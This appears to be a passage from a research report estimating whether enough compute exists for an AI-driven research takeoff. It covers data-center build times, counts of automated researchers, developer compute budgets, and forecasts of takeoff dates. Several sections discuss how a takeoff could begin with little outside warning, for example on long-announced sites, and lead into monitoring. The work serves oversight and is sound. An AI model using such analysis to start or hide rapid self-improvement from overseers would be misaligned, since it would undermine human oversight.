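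The exact figure is very uncertain. McDonald expects 16.7 GW in the United States in 2026, slightly more than Sightline had scheduled for the entire world before allowing for delays, so the two evidently count different things. Both estimates still show a large gap between what companies announce and what they build, and even McDonald's reduced total would be several times the power used by all AI chips operating at the end of 2025.

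### Equipment and chips that set the pace

FXStreet attributes the delays mainly to electrical equipment. According to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, a large transformer takes an average of 128 weeks to arrive, and the type that connects a generator to the grid takes 144. Both waits are about twice as long as xAI needed to bring Colossus 2 to a gigawatt. A builder in a hurry must therefore order transformers long before it starts construction, or find some that another project no longer needs.

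New power plants can take even longer. Plants that started operating in 2025 did so a median of more than five years after requesting a grid connection, according to Berkeley Lab figures cited by FXStreet. Three-quarters of the plants and storage projects that applied between 2000 and 2020 had withdrawn by the end of 2025. These figures cover electricity suppliers rather than the data centers that need the electricity.

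Many builders avoid the wait by installing gas turbines on site. McDonald forecasts 24.9 GW for 2027, including 10.7 GW from data centers with their own power. Dwarkesh Podcast reported that the three largest turbine makers expected to sell about 100 GW of generating capacity over five years, across all customers. They were wary of building new factories because demand had collapsed after their last big expansion, in the early 2000s. Dwarkesh Podcast argues that AI companies could overcome this reluctance by paying more. Doubling the price of power generation would raise it only from 7% to 14% of a data center's original cost, which might be worth paying to avoid leaving expensive chips idle.

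The rules for connecting to the grid may also change. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the American grid, gave six regional grid operators 60 days to respond to its preliminary finding that their rules for large customers were unjust and unreasonable. Companies may have to pay more of the cost of upgrades before they can draw power. This could drive out speculative projects and shorten the queue for the richest developers.

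Chip production has separate limits. An AI processor needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it, joined to it by a process called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, by value. Makers of AI chips can still take processor production away from phones, but they can gain little of this memory or packaging by displacing other customers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes memory as perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. By May 2026, memory accounted for nearly two-thirds of the component costs of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

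The evidence for 2025 suggests that chips were the constraint, although FXStreet says they are not. If power had been the main problem, delivered chips should have waited longer to be switched on. At CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, the time from delivery to earning money instead fell from about three months in May 2025 to weeks by the end of the year. One company is weak evidence, however, and delays at Microsoft's suppliers suggest that finished data centers were scarcer in 2026.

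Any of these limits would lengthen the wait for a campus that a developer started during a takeoff.

### Whether the boom is front-loaded

Spending has risen every year, and the companies expect it to rise again in 2027, so the boom has not so far been front-loaded in the usual sense that most of the work comes early. When a stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year, 62% of the chips that exist at the end of each year arrived during that year. On that trend, a developer at the end of 2027 would be working mostly with chips delivered in 2027.

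McDonald forecasts an early peak, with 24.9 GW arriving in 2027 and only about 13 to 15 GW in each of the following three years. His method may have produced much of this decline, because he looked in January 2026 for signed agreements and signs of progress, and many projects that will open in 2029 or 2030 would not yet have had either.

The word doesn't fit customer demand if it instead means that companies are building compute before anyone needs it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply. Google says it has more demand for its data centers than it can satisfy, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

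Companies could still be building data centers before a takeoff needs the compute, but spending records cannot show when the software will be ready. If the world's compute keeps growing at the past year's rate, a takeoff that starts a year later would start with about 2.6 times as much.

### Capacity that will arrive and capacity that someone could stop

The nearer a project is to operation, the less likely it is that a change of plan will stop it. The sizes below come from different counts, so they cannot be added together:

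| Stage | Approximate size | What could still stop it | Effect on warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips already working | 12–16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | A shutdown | No construction delay |
| Chips sold but not yet working | 4–8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | A lack of power or finished space | A delay of weeks or months, with little to see from outside |
| Sites under construction | At least 20.6 GW | Missing equipment, a builder's bankruptcy or a decision not to buy chips | A delay of months or longer, with no new start to notice |
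| Sites announced but not started | About 115 GW | A change of plan, or refusal of a permit or grid connection | Nearly the full construction delay, but a start would surprise few people |

Chips already sold and most sites under construction count as committed capacity, while sites that have only been announced do not. Alphabet's $924 billion in purchase commitments falls between the two, because nobody outside the company knows how much of it Alphabet could cancel or postpone.

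The announced sites hardly help a developer that needs compute soon, although some already have land, permits or a place in the queue for power. Their larger effect is to make construction less informative as a warning sign, and a site can have this effect even if nobody ever builds it. With 115 GW of projects waiting, a developer that learned its AI could drive a takeoff could start work on a campus it had announced two years earlier, and outsiders would see a late project getting under way.

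A government that wanted to restore some delay could refuse connections or permits to projects that haven't started. It would find this much harder once a campus was running and had paying customers.

### Too many data centers, or too few

Many investors think the companies are spending too much. After the third-quarter results, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft lost about $900 billion in market value in one day. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capex, was $62 billion over the previous 12 months, 70% less than a year earlier. Only Microsoft still had positive free cash flow for the quarter. Epoch AI had calculated in June that capex at these four companies and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The companies increasingly need outside money. Business Standard reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion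 by selling shares and that Meta is considering $95 billion.

The companies reply that customers are waiting. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, Microsoft's Azure grew by 48% and Amazon's cloud business by 39%. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says the company can afford its plan.

McDonald thinks investors are worried about the wrong thing and that the industry will build less than its customers want. If he is right, companies that own power supplies or make scarce equipment will be able to charge more. Janus Henderson manages investors' money, so it has an interest in which companies they favor. A trader wrote the FXStreet article, which ends with advice on what to bet against, and Jassy has to persuade shareholders to keep paying for data centers. Epoch AI says it counts chips to understand AI progress, not to analyze the industry's finances, which is one reason to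 give its figures more weight.

Investors and McDonald could both be right, because the companies may build more than their revenue justifies but still far less than they have announced.

Overbuilding followed by a slump would leave the machines in place and make them cheaper to rent. FXStreet expects the first failures among small developers that have borrowed to finish a building with power but no tenant. A developer close to a takeoff could take over such buildings and would then have to wait only for chips. But ordinary construction would mostly stop in a slump, so a company that suddenly started a huge campus would stand out far more than it would now.

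If the industry builds too little, a developer whose software was ready might have to wait for more compute. But customers would be short of compute too, and unfinished campuses would be so common that observers couldn't tell from them that the developer had started waiting.

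## Compute accounts of what the installed machines could run

A developer would not have to wait for unfinished campuses if its working machines could already run enough automated researchers. Chan and colleagues give the calculation behind their figure of "at least millions" in the supplementary materials to their paper, with OpenAI as the example:

effective researchers = tokens generated per day / tokens per researcher-day

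10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

By this calculation, the machines could match the output of 20 million human researchers. Chan and colleagues think a researcher-day could take ten times more or fewer tokens than the calculation assumes, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers.

### Where the two inputs come from

The method follows Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025. Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s and used 44% of them, about 480,000, to run finished models. Chips running models seldom come near their peak speed, so Epoch AI assumed they ran at 5% to 30% of it, which gives about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably needs 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, so OpenAI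 could generate very roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI also estimated the number from usage. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, with a quarter added for businesses that connect their own software to the models, that makes 20 trillion tokens a day. Because the message length is assumed, the agreement between the two methods is only mildly reassuring. Epoch AI's combined median is 19 trillion, and Chan and colleagues use the round figure of 10 trillion.

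The number of tokens equivalent to a day of research is much harder to estimate. Chan and colleagues take their figure from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Epoch AI tried two other measures. The first is based on the speed at which people think, about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in a working day. The second is based on tests by the evaluation organization METR, in which GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. A full day of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens.

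Epoch AI used these measures to estimate a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It called the calculation speculative and noted that the workers could do only the tasks that AI can already do. An older method, which assumes that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, gives a far lower figure of about 115,000 brains for OpenAI's machines.

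01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), published on a personal website, estimates that global compute could support only 6.8 million AI workers. It assumes each worker generates 57.6 million output tokens a month, or about 2.9 million per working day, nearly six times the RE-Bench figure. One of its methods also starts from AI companies' revenue, so it measures the work that customers buy, which may be much less than the machines could do.

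### Supply against a need of 2.7 million

These numbers mean little without an estimate of how many automated researchers a takeoff needs. At the starting point of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, with 30 AI systems per human researcher at 30 times human speed, a developer with 3,000 researchers (an illustrative number) needs:

3,000 × 30 × 30 = 2.7 million effective researchers

That is about 14% of Chan and colleagues' central estimate and more than their lowest. Neither paper makes this comparison, and the two were not written to be combined. The 3,000 is at least plausible, since Anthropic had about 5,300 employees of all kinds in September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi.

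The answer depends heavily on the value of a researcher-day. The table divides the same 10 trillion tokens a day by each figure:

| Basis for one researcher-day | Tokens | Effective researchers | Share needed for 2.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 42 million | 6% |
| Models on RE-Bench | 500,000 | 20 million | 14% |
| GPT-5 on METR's software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 1.3 to 12.5 million | 22% to 216% |
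| 01.me's digital employee | 2.9 million | 3.5 million | 78% |
| Chan and colleagues' highest figure | 5 million | 2 million | 135% |

GPT-5 is newer than the models in the RE-Bench study and used more tokens, so 20 million effective researchers looks somewhat high for the machines OpenAI had in 2025. But OpenAI has more machines now. If its stock grew as fast as the world's, about 2.6-fold in a year, Epoch AI's figure of 19 trillion tokens a day would have risen to about 49 trillion by late 2026. Even at 8 million tokens per researcher-day, that would be enough for about 6 million effective researchers.

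Thirty systems working at 30 times human speed would need as many tokens as 900 ordinary researchers, but each system would also have to produce them faster. A researcher who produces 500,000 tokens in an eight-hour day averages about 17 a second, so a system 30 times as fast must produce about 520 a second. The 01.me estimate implies 100 a second. Speeding up each request usually means processing fewer requests at once, which reduces the total number of tokens a chip produces. Epoch AI acknowledges that it glossed over speed. If the fast systems also worked 24 hours a day, they would use three times as many tokens a day, or about 40% of the central estimate.

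Research may also take more chip time per token than other work. A model on a long task must read a growing record from memory for each new token, so the processors sit idle more of the time. Epoch AI mentions this as a reason real output could be lower than it calculated.

However, a takeoff might start with far fewer effective researchers than Davidson and Houlden assume. Ten systems per human researcher, each running at ten times human speed, would amount to only 300,000 effective researchers, or 15% of the lowest estimate from Chan and colleagues.

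### If experts cost more to run

All of these figures assume that an AI system with the ability of an expert researcher would need no more compute to run than today's systems. Nobody can check this until such a system exists, which may be soon. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 it might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI.

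The first expert-level system could well be larger than current models or generate far more text before reaching an answer. If it needed ten times as much compute for each researcher-day, the central estimate would drop from 20 million to 2 million, and the developer in the example would not have enough machines.

The shortage might not last. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, measured on five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill. At that rate, a tenfold shortage would disappear in about 11 months. It would take longer on machines a developer has already installed, because part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware and only better software would let those machines do more.

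It would probably still be shorter than the time needed to build a new campus at the pace of most American sites. A developer in this position could also add machines and reduce the compute each AI researcher needs at the same time.

### Chips for experiments and training

The calculation leaves out the machines for experiments and training, because it counts only the 44% of OpenAI's compute that ran finished models.

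On the central estimate, OpenAI could have run 2.7 million effective researchers on about 65,000 H100s, or 6% of its 2025 total, with almost no need to divert chips from experiments. On the lowest estimate, the same workforce would have needed about 650,000 H100s, leaving only about 450,000 for experiments, training and all of OpenAI's customers.

Even in the favorable case, each researcher would get very little compute. The other 56% of OpenAI's compute came to about 620,000 H100s. That is about 200 chips each for 3,000 people, but less than a quarter of a chip each for 2.7 million effective researchers, and the same chips would also have to train the next model. A system that designs an experiment in ten minutes instead of five hours must also still wait just as long for the result.

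How much progress such a workforce could make with so few experiments depends on whether labor can replace them, which remains unsettled in growth models. Judging by the token count, a leading developer probably has enough machines to supply the labor for a takeoff, but the count therefore doesn't establish that it has enough to make full use of that labor.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI divide their compute

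Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public gives a fairly detailed view of one developer's compute budget in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used it to estimate the division:

| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free users, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
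| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between these two periods, yet the share of its compute budget spent on serving customers fell. These are shares of spending, so they match shares of machines only if a chip costs about the same whatever it is used for.

OpenAI's figure of 44% for running models is a year older and comes from press reports rather than accounts. The two figures also use different definitions, because Tom's Hardware counts Anthropic's own use of Claude as research. Both suggest that more than half of a leading developer's compute already goes to building AI rather than serving paying customers.

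The last category in Anthropic's budget combines compute used to run Claude for the company's own researchers with compute used to test their ideas. The split between the two would show how much automated labor already competes with experiments for compute. Chan and colleagues ask governments to consider requiring companies to report this split.

No physical barrier seems to separate these uses. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides that compute among them. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that allocating compute badly could leave it unable to train competitive models or serve its customers adequately.

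### Signs that compute is scarce

If many machines stood idle, developers would have no reason to turn customers away. Anthropic says it has consistently had more demand than compute, and before May 2026 it restricted even paying subscribers. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, in Tom's Hardware, describes message caps, lower limits at busy hours and time-based ceilings on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

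Anthropic imposed these restrictions in a half-year when about two-thirds of its compute budget went to research and other internal work. The shortage that customers noticed therefore resulted partly from how the company chose to divide its machines. It could have relaxed the limits by doing less research, though its next model might then have been weaker.

Prices also point to scarcity. Rents for old H100s were rising in the spring. Rijo reports that in the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, paying "significantly more" than in its multi-year contracts. Its entire compute bill had averaged about $4.5 billion a quarter in the first half of the year. The short-term purchases and a $2.0 billion accounting charge for matching employees' donations helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million.

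Anthropic is about to sell shares, so it has an interest in telling investors that customers want more than it can supply. Its slower growth in the third quarter, which Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also has other possible explanations. thezvi attributes it largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with competitors' models. But revenue still rose 47% in three months, and Anthropic would be unlikely to spend $5.0 billion on machines it didn't need, so the purchases are better evidence of demand than the prospectus's description.

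### What the Colossus 1 lease shows

Anthropic got some of its extra capacity by renting Colossus 1 from a competitor. When it announced the deal, it said it would double the five-hour limits on Claude Code and stop restricting Pro and Max subscribers at busy times, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude*. It also raised the limit on how much text its smallest business customers could submit to Opus models from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens per minute.

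SpaceX, xAI's owner, was willing to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic because it had trouble using the site. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report of mismatched chips and delays in connecting the site to SpaceX's other data centers. SpaceX told investors that the deal let it earn money from unused compute, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. SpaceX therefore had spare machines at a time when Anthropic was rationing its customers' usage.

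Mixing chip types seriously hampers a large training run, where thousands of chips must work in step. It matters much less for running finished models, because each copy needs only a small group of chips. That is why Anthropic could use Colossus 1 to serve customers, and the site would be equally suitable for running automated researchers. At the ratio in Chan and colleagues' calculation, a site equivalent to 300,000 H100s could run about 12 million effective researchers on the central estimate, or 1.2 million on the lowest. The example requires 2.7 million, which is between the two estimates.

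The original agreement set a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower price in May and June 2026. That price covers capacity at both Colossus sites, so it doesn't show the rent per chip at Colossus 1. Anthropic has since rented more capacity. By October, the ceiling on its payments to SpaceX had reached $120.5 billion, and its monthly bill is due to rise to about $3.1 billion when all the capacity arrives in December.

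SpaceX's spare machines were unusual, and Anthropic has now taken them. A second developer in the same position might find nothing comparable to rent or have to outbid a company already using the machines.

### Compute that exists and compute that is free

Enough machines probably exist already to run the AI labor a takeoff would need, but they are in use. If Anthropic had cut off every customer in the first half of 2026, it could have increased its research compute by at most about half, and it would have lost nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar's worth of compute it took from paying customers.

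The owner of rented machines may want them back. According to Tom's Hardware, either party can cancel the SpaceX agreement on 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in January and March 2027. If SpaceX came to believe that its own AI or Anthropic's could drive a takeoff, it might decide that the machines were worth more than the rent and cancel.

More compute could become available if customer demand grows more slowly than the hardware. Anthropic's compute commitments and leases come to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for capacity it will receive over the coming years. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, almost six times Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the first half of 2026. Anthropic warns that new hardware may arrive before the revenue to pay for it. It must pay Google and Amazon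 minimum amounts whether or not it uses the machines, so running automated researchers on machines that customers didn't need would cost it very little extra.

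## Forecasts of whether the compute would be in place first

How much of the hardware for a takeoff would already be in place depends on when the takeoff starts, and forecasters disagree about that by more than 20 years.

### The newest dates for automated research

The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading developer would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 it published a simple way to estimate when one will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast and that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months. He thought an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of around May 2028.

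Three months later the group moved its dates forward. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This is a higher bar, met when a company would rather have the AI and no human researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

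They relied mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, in compute or anything else, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

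The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This is some evidence for a software-driven takeoff, but compute was not held fixed. Anthropic's spending on compute for research and training rose about fivefold in a year, so extra experiments could explain part of the gain.

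In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the report, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of capability progress. Training compute and better algorithms both raise capability, so if only the algorithms speed up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Algorithmic progress depends on both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, progress rises with the square root of labor, so labor must increase about four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because months of faster work have used up some of the easier discoveries. She writes that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

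OpenAI has a target rather than a forecast. It hopes to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment research.

The Forecasting Research Institute's post *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports much later dates from a panel surveyed in April and May 2026, but for a more demanding milestone. The institute counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A takeoff could begin years before any AI met that standard. The survey also came six months before METR's report, although the panel had already raised its expectations of AI's impact since the summer of 2025.

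| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company target |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | About May 2028, on Kokotajlo's inputs | Development as fast as technically feasible |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | AGI | 2047 (median) | AGI arrives before 2100 |
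| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI | 2050 (median) | AGI arrives before 2100 |

### Dates for the machines

If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in early 2027, most of the hardware developers have planned for that year will not be running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI expects its data-center capacity to grow from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Meta's Hyperion data center should start in the first quarter of 2028, the same quarter in which OpenAI aims to have its automated researcher.

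Builders have already broken ground on most of the data centers that will open in 2027, so a takeoff that year would not depend on new sites. By late 2028, campuses that companies start building in 2027 could also supply compute.

The dates for software and hardware are linked. Compute is an input to the AI Futures Project's model, so a shortage of chips would delay the software too, making it less likely that the software will be ready long before the hardware. The model leaves out any unusual speed-up in chip production during a takeoff. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thinks that including it would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

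A pause in research that let construction continue would pull the dates apart.

### AI 2027's compute forecast against the record

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI appears by the end of 2027. Dean (2025) estimated in *Compute Forecast* how much hardware would exist by then. He expected memory and advanced packaging to limit growth in chip production to 1.65-fold a year, and chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year. Together, these would increase the computing power produced annually by about 2.2-fold a year.

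The later figures in this table come from Epoch AI's chip counts and the extrapolation from them:

| End of year | Dean's forecast (million H100-equivalents) | Later figure (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 (estimate of the past) | About 7 sold |
| 2025 | 18 | About 20 sold, 12–16 working |
| 2026 | 40 | About 53 sold, 30–40 working (extrapolation) |
| 2027 | 100 | About 140 sold, if growth continues |

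Dean's forecast for 2025 was good, partly because two errors offset each other. He seems to have started from too high a figure for 2024 and then expected the stock to roughly double, when it tripled. Some of the difference in 2024 may come from his definition, which included any chip at least a quarter as efficient as an H100. He was also forecasting only eight months ahead. His figure for 2026 is at the top of the range for working chips but well below the number sold.

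He probably underestimated spending. He expected worldwide spending on AI data centers to be $600 billion in 2026. Four American companies alone plan $720–740 billion of capital spending that year, though not all of it is for AI.

Dean's forecast for the leading developer matters more, because a takeoff would begin inside one company. He expected OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute to rise about 1.5-fold a year, from 5% at the end of 2024 to as much as 20% at the end of 2027. That path implies 7.5% at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates 10–15%, so compute became concentrated roughly a year sooner than he expected.

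Dean also assumed that AI's work on chip design would add little before 2028. The takeoff in *AI 2027* therefore runs almost entirely on hardware that companies would have built anyway.

Even people who follow compute closely have found it hard to predict at this level. The forecasting site Metaculus opened *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025) in September 2025 with a range from 15 million to 200 million, apparently in H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) suggests that the world passed the bottom of that range two years before the 2028 date.

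### How much of the stock the boom would have supplied

Dean put the stock at 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. Over 90% of the chips that exist at the end of 2026 therefore date from the boom years of 2024–2026. Their share of a later stock depends on how fast the stock grows afterwards. If it grows by a factor g each year, then after n years:

share installed by the end of 2026 = 1 / gⁿ

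| Growth after 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | End of 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock grows 2.6-fold a year, as in the past year | 38% | 15% | 2% | Almost 0 |
| Stock doubles every year | 50% | 25% | 6% | Almost 0 |
| Stock grows 2.6-fold in 2027, then chip output grows 1.69-fold a year | 38% | 19% | 6% | Almost 0 |
| Stock grows 1.3-fold a year | 77% | 59% | 35% | 0.4% |
| Chip sales stay at their 2026 level | 62% | 45% | 29% | 7% |
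| Chip sales halve every year | 76% | 68% | 63% | 62% |

The table leaves out the effect of chips wearing out, so the last column is far too high in the slower cases. The third row follows Dean, who expects shortages of factory capacity to slow the growth in chip production to 1.25-fold a year after 2027. With his 1.35-fold gain in efficiency, output would then grow 1.69-fold a year.

If the stock of machines keeps growing at the past year's rate, those from before 2027 would make up about 85% of it at the end of February 2027, the median date in one of Lifland and colleagues' models, but only about half by the end of September, the latest date from their simplest method.

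If a takeoff happened in 2030, very little of its hardware would have come from the 2024–2026 boom unless growth slowed sharply. Even if sales stayed flat, the boom's share would be no more than a third. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, includes a forecast of rapid growth instead, with about ten times as many AI chips at the end of 2028 as in August 2026.

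The older machines' share is probably even lower for the work automated researchers do. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates how many long agent tasks the world's chips could handle at once, which depends heavily on memory. This capacity grew 4.6-fold while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Another year at that rate would reduce the older machines' share to 22%. Epoch AI expects slower growth, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the estimate. Upgrading from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300 raised modeled capacity per chip eightfold, but the next upgrade should raise it only about 2.2-fold. In a test with a real model, the GB300 reached only about half of what the estimate implied.

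A takeoff might need no more compute than developers had at the end of 2026, so the older machines could be enough even if they make up a small share of the total in 2030. But if a takeoff in 2030 needs most of that year's compute, it will depend on campuses that nobody has started yet.

### What outlasts the chips

Evidence on how long AI chips stay in service is limited. The modeling in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that OpenAI's chips remain in its fleet for several years. Rents for four-year-old H100s rose in the spring of 2026, which suggests that owners keep old chips longer when compute is scarce.

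If chips last five years, those installed during the boom would retire between 2029 and 2031. By the end of 2030, all the chips installed before 2026 would be gone, and these made up about 38% of the stock at the end of 2026. If the stock grows 1.3-fold a year, chips installed by the end of 2026 would make up about 22% of the stock in 2030, compared with 35% if none were retired. None of them would be left in the late 2040s.

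Land, buildings and grid connections should last much longer than chips. A company that replaces old chips in a working data center doesn't have to wait over two years for a large transformer or apply for a new power supply. There is no direct evidence on how long a refit takes, but two cases give a rough idea. xAI turned an old factory into Colossus 1 in about four months, and Epoch AI allows five months to fit out a new building once it has a roof. A refit would probably take months, compared with 16 to 36 months for most new campuses. It could take longer if the new chips needed different cooling or more power per rack.

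Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the boom's share of power capacity would shrink more slowly than its share of compute. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year and performance per watt grows 1.6-fold, the power needed grows about 1.6-fold a year. Sites running at the end of 2026 would then provide about 14% of the power in use at the end of 2030, although their original chips would provide only 2% of the compute. Dean expects the power needed per H100-equivalent to fall by only about 19% a year, which would lower those sites' share of power to 5%.

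If growth in compute slowed to 1.6-fold a year and efficiency kept improving at its current pace, owners could in principle supply all of that growth by replacing chips at existing sites, without building new campuses. So a boom that ended in a slump could still shorten the wait for a takeoff in the 2030s, even after every chip from 2026 had been scrapped. The developer would need to buy new chips, and someone would need to have kept the power connection.

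### How much weight the dates deserve

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates a long way in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. By April, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Eli Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Less than three months earlier, the version of the model with the most aggressive inputs had given under a 4% chance to the AI-driven acceleration that the group now infers from METR's report.

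If METR's findings are correct, the forecasters were right to change their minds. But the published report leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. METR also warned that the index it used covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is. Cotra's calculation and the new AI Futures dates both rest largely on this one report, so their agreement adds little independent support.

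Even some people who expect rapid progress think the November dates are too early. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He thinks forecasters should have revised their dates months earlier and that some are now overreacting.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam challenges the forecasts more broadly, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, where tasks are messier than on benchmarks. From June to October, the length of tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Naam has little comparable data from Anthropic, so he and METR could both be right about different companies. They could also be measuring different things, since better scores on well-defined tasks may not carry over to messy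 ones.

Scorecards can hide this difference. In August the AI Futures Project judged that reality was moving at about 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. An objection to an earlier grade of 65%, quoted on Second Thoughts, was that it mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-center construction. The group estimated that AI's effect on the speed of research was then only 17% of what the scenario predicted. A reply on the same page pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction. The August scorecard no longer included the compute predictions for late 2025.

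Older forecasts show the same split between hardware and software. A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's review of forecasts Cotra and Davidson made several years ago. The review says they were close on spending and the price of computing, so they more or less predicted the data-center boom. But they expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, improving by 30% a year gives less than a fourfold gain, while 200% a year gives a 243-fold gain.

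Short-range forecasts of capability have not done much better. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she thought this was much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. The 95% interval for that measurement was wide, from 5 to 66 hours.

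Forecasts of hardware for the next year or two deserve considerably more weight than forecasts of when AI will automate research. Factories, contracts and half-finished buildings limit the error in the hardware forecasts, but a single report can shift the forecast date for automated research by three years. At current growth, an error of that size determines whether machines from 2026 supply most of the compute for a takeoff or very little of it.

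## Monitoring evidence on what could warn once the capacity exists

Once the computers needed for a takeoff are running, outsiders can tell that the takeoff has begun only from how the owners use them. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem in Iran, where the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb.

### Iran's centrifuges and breakout time

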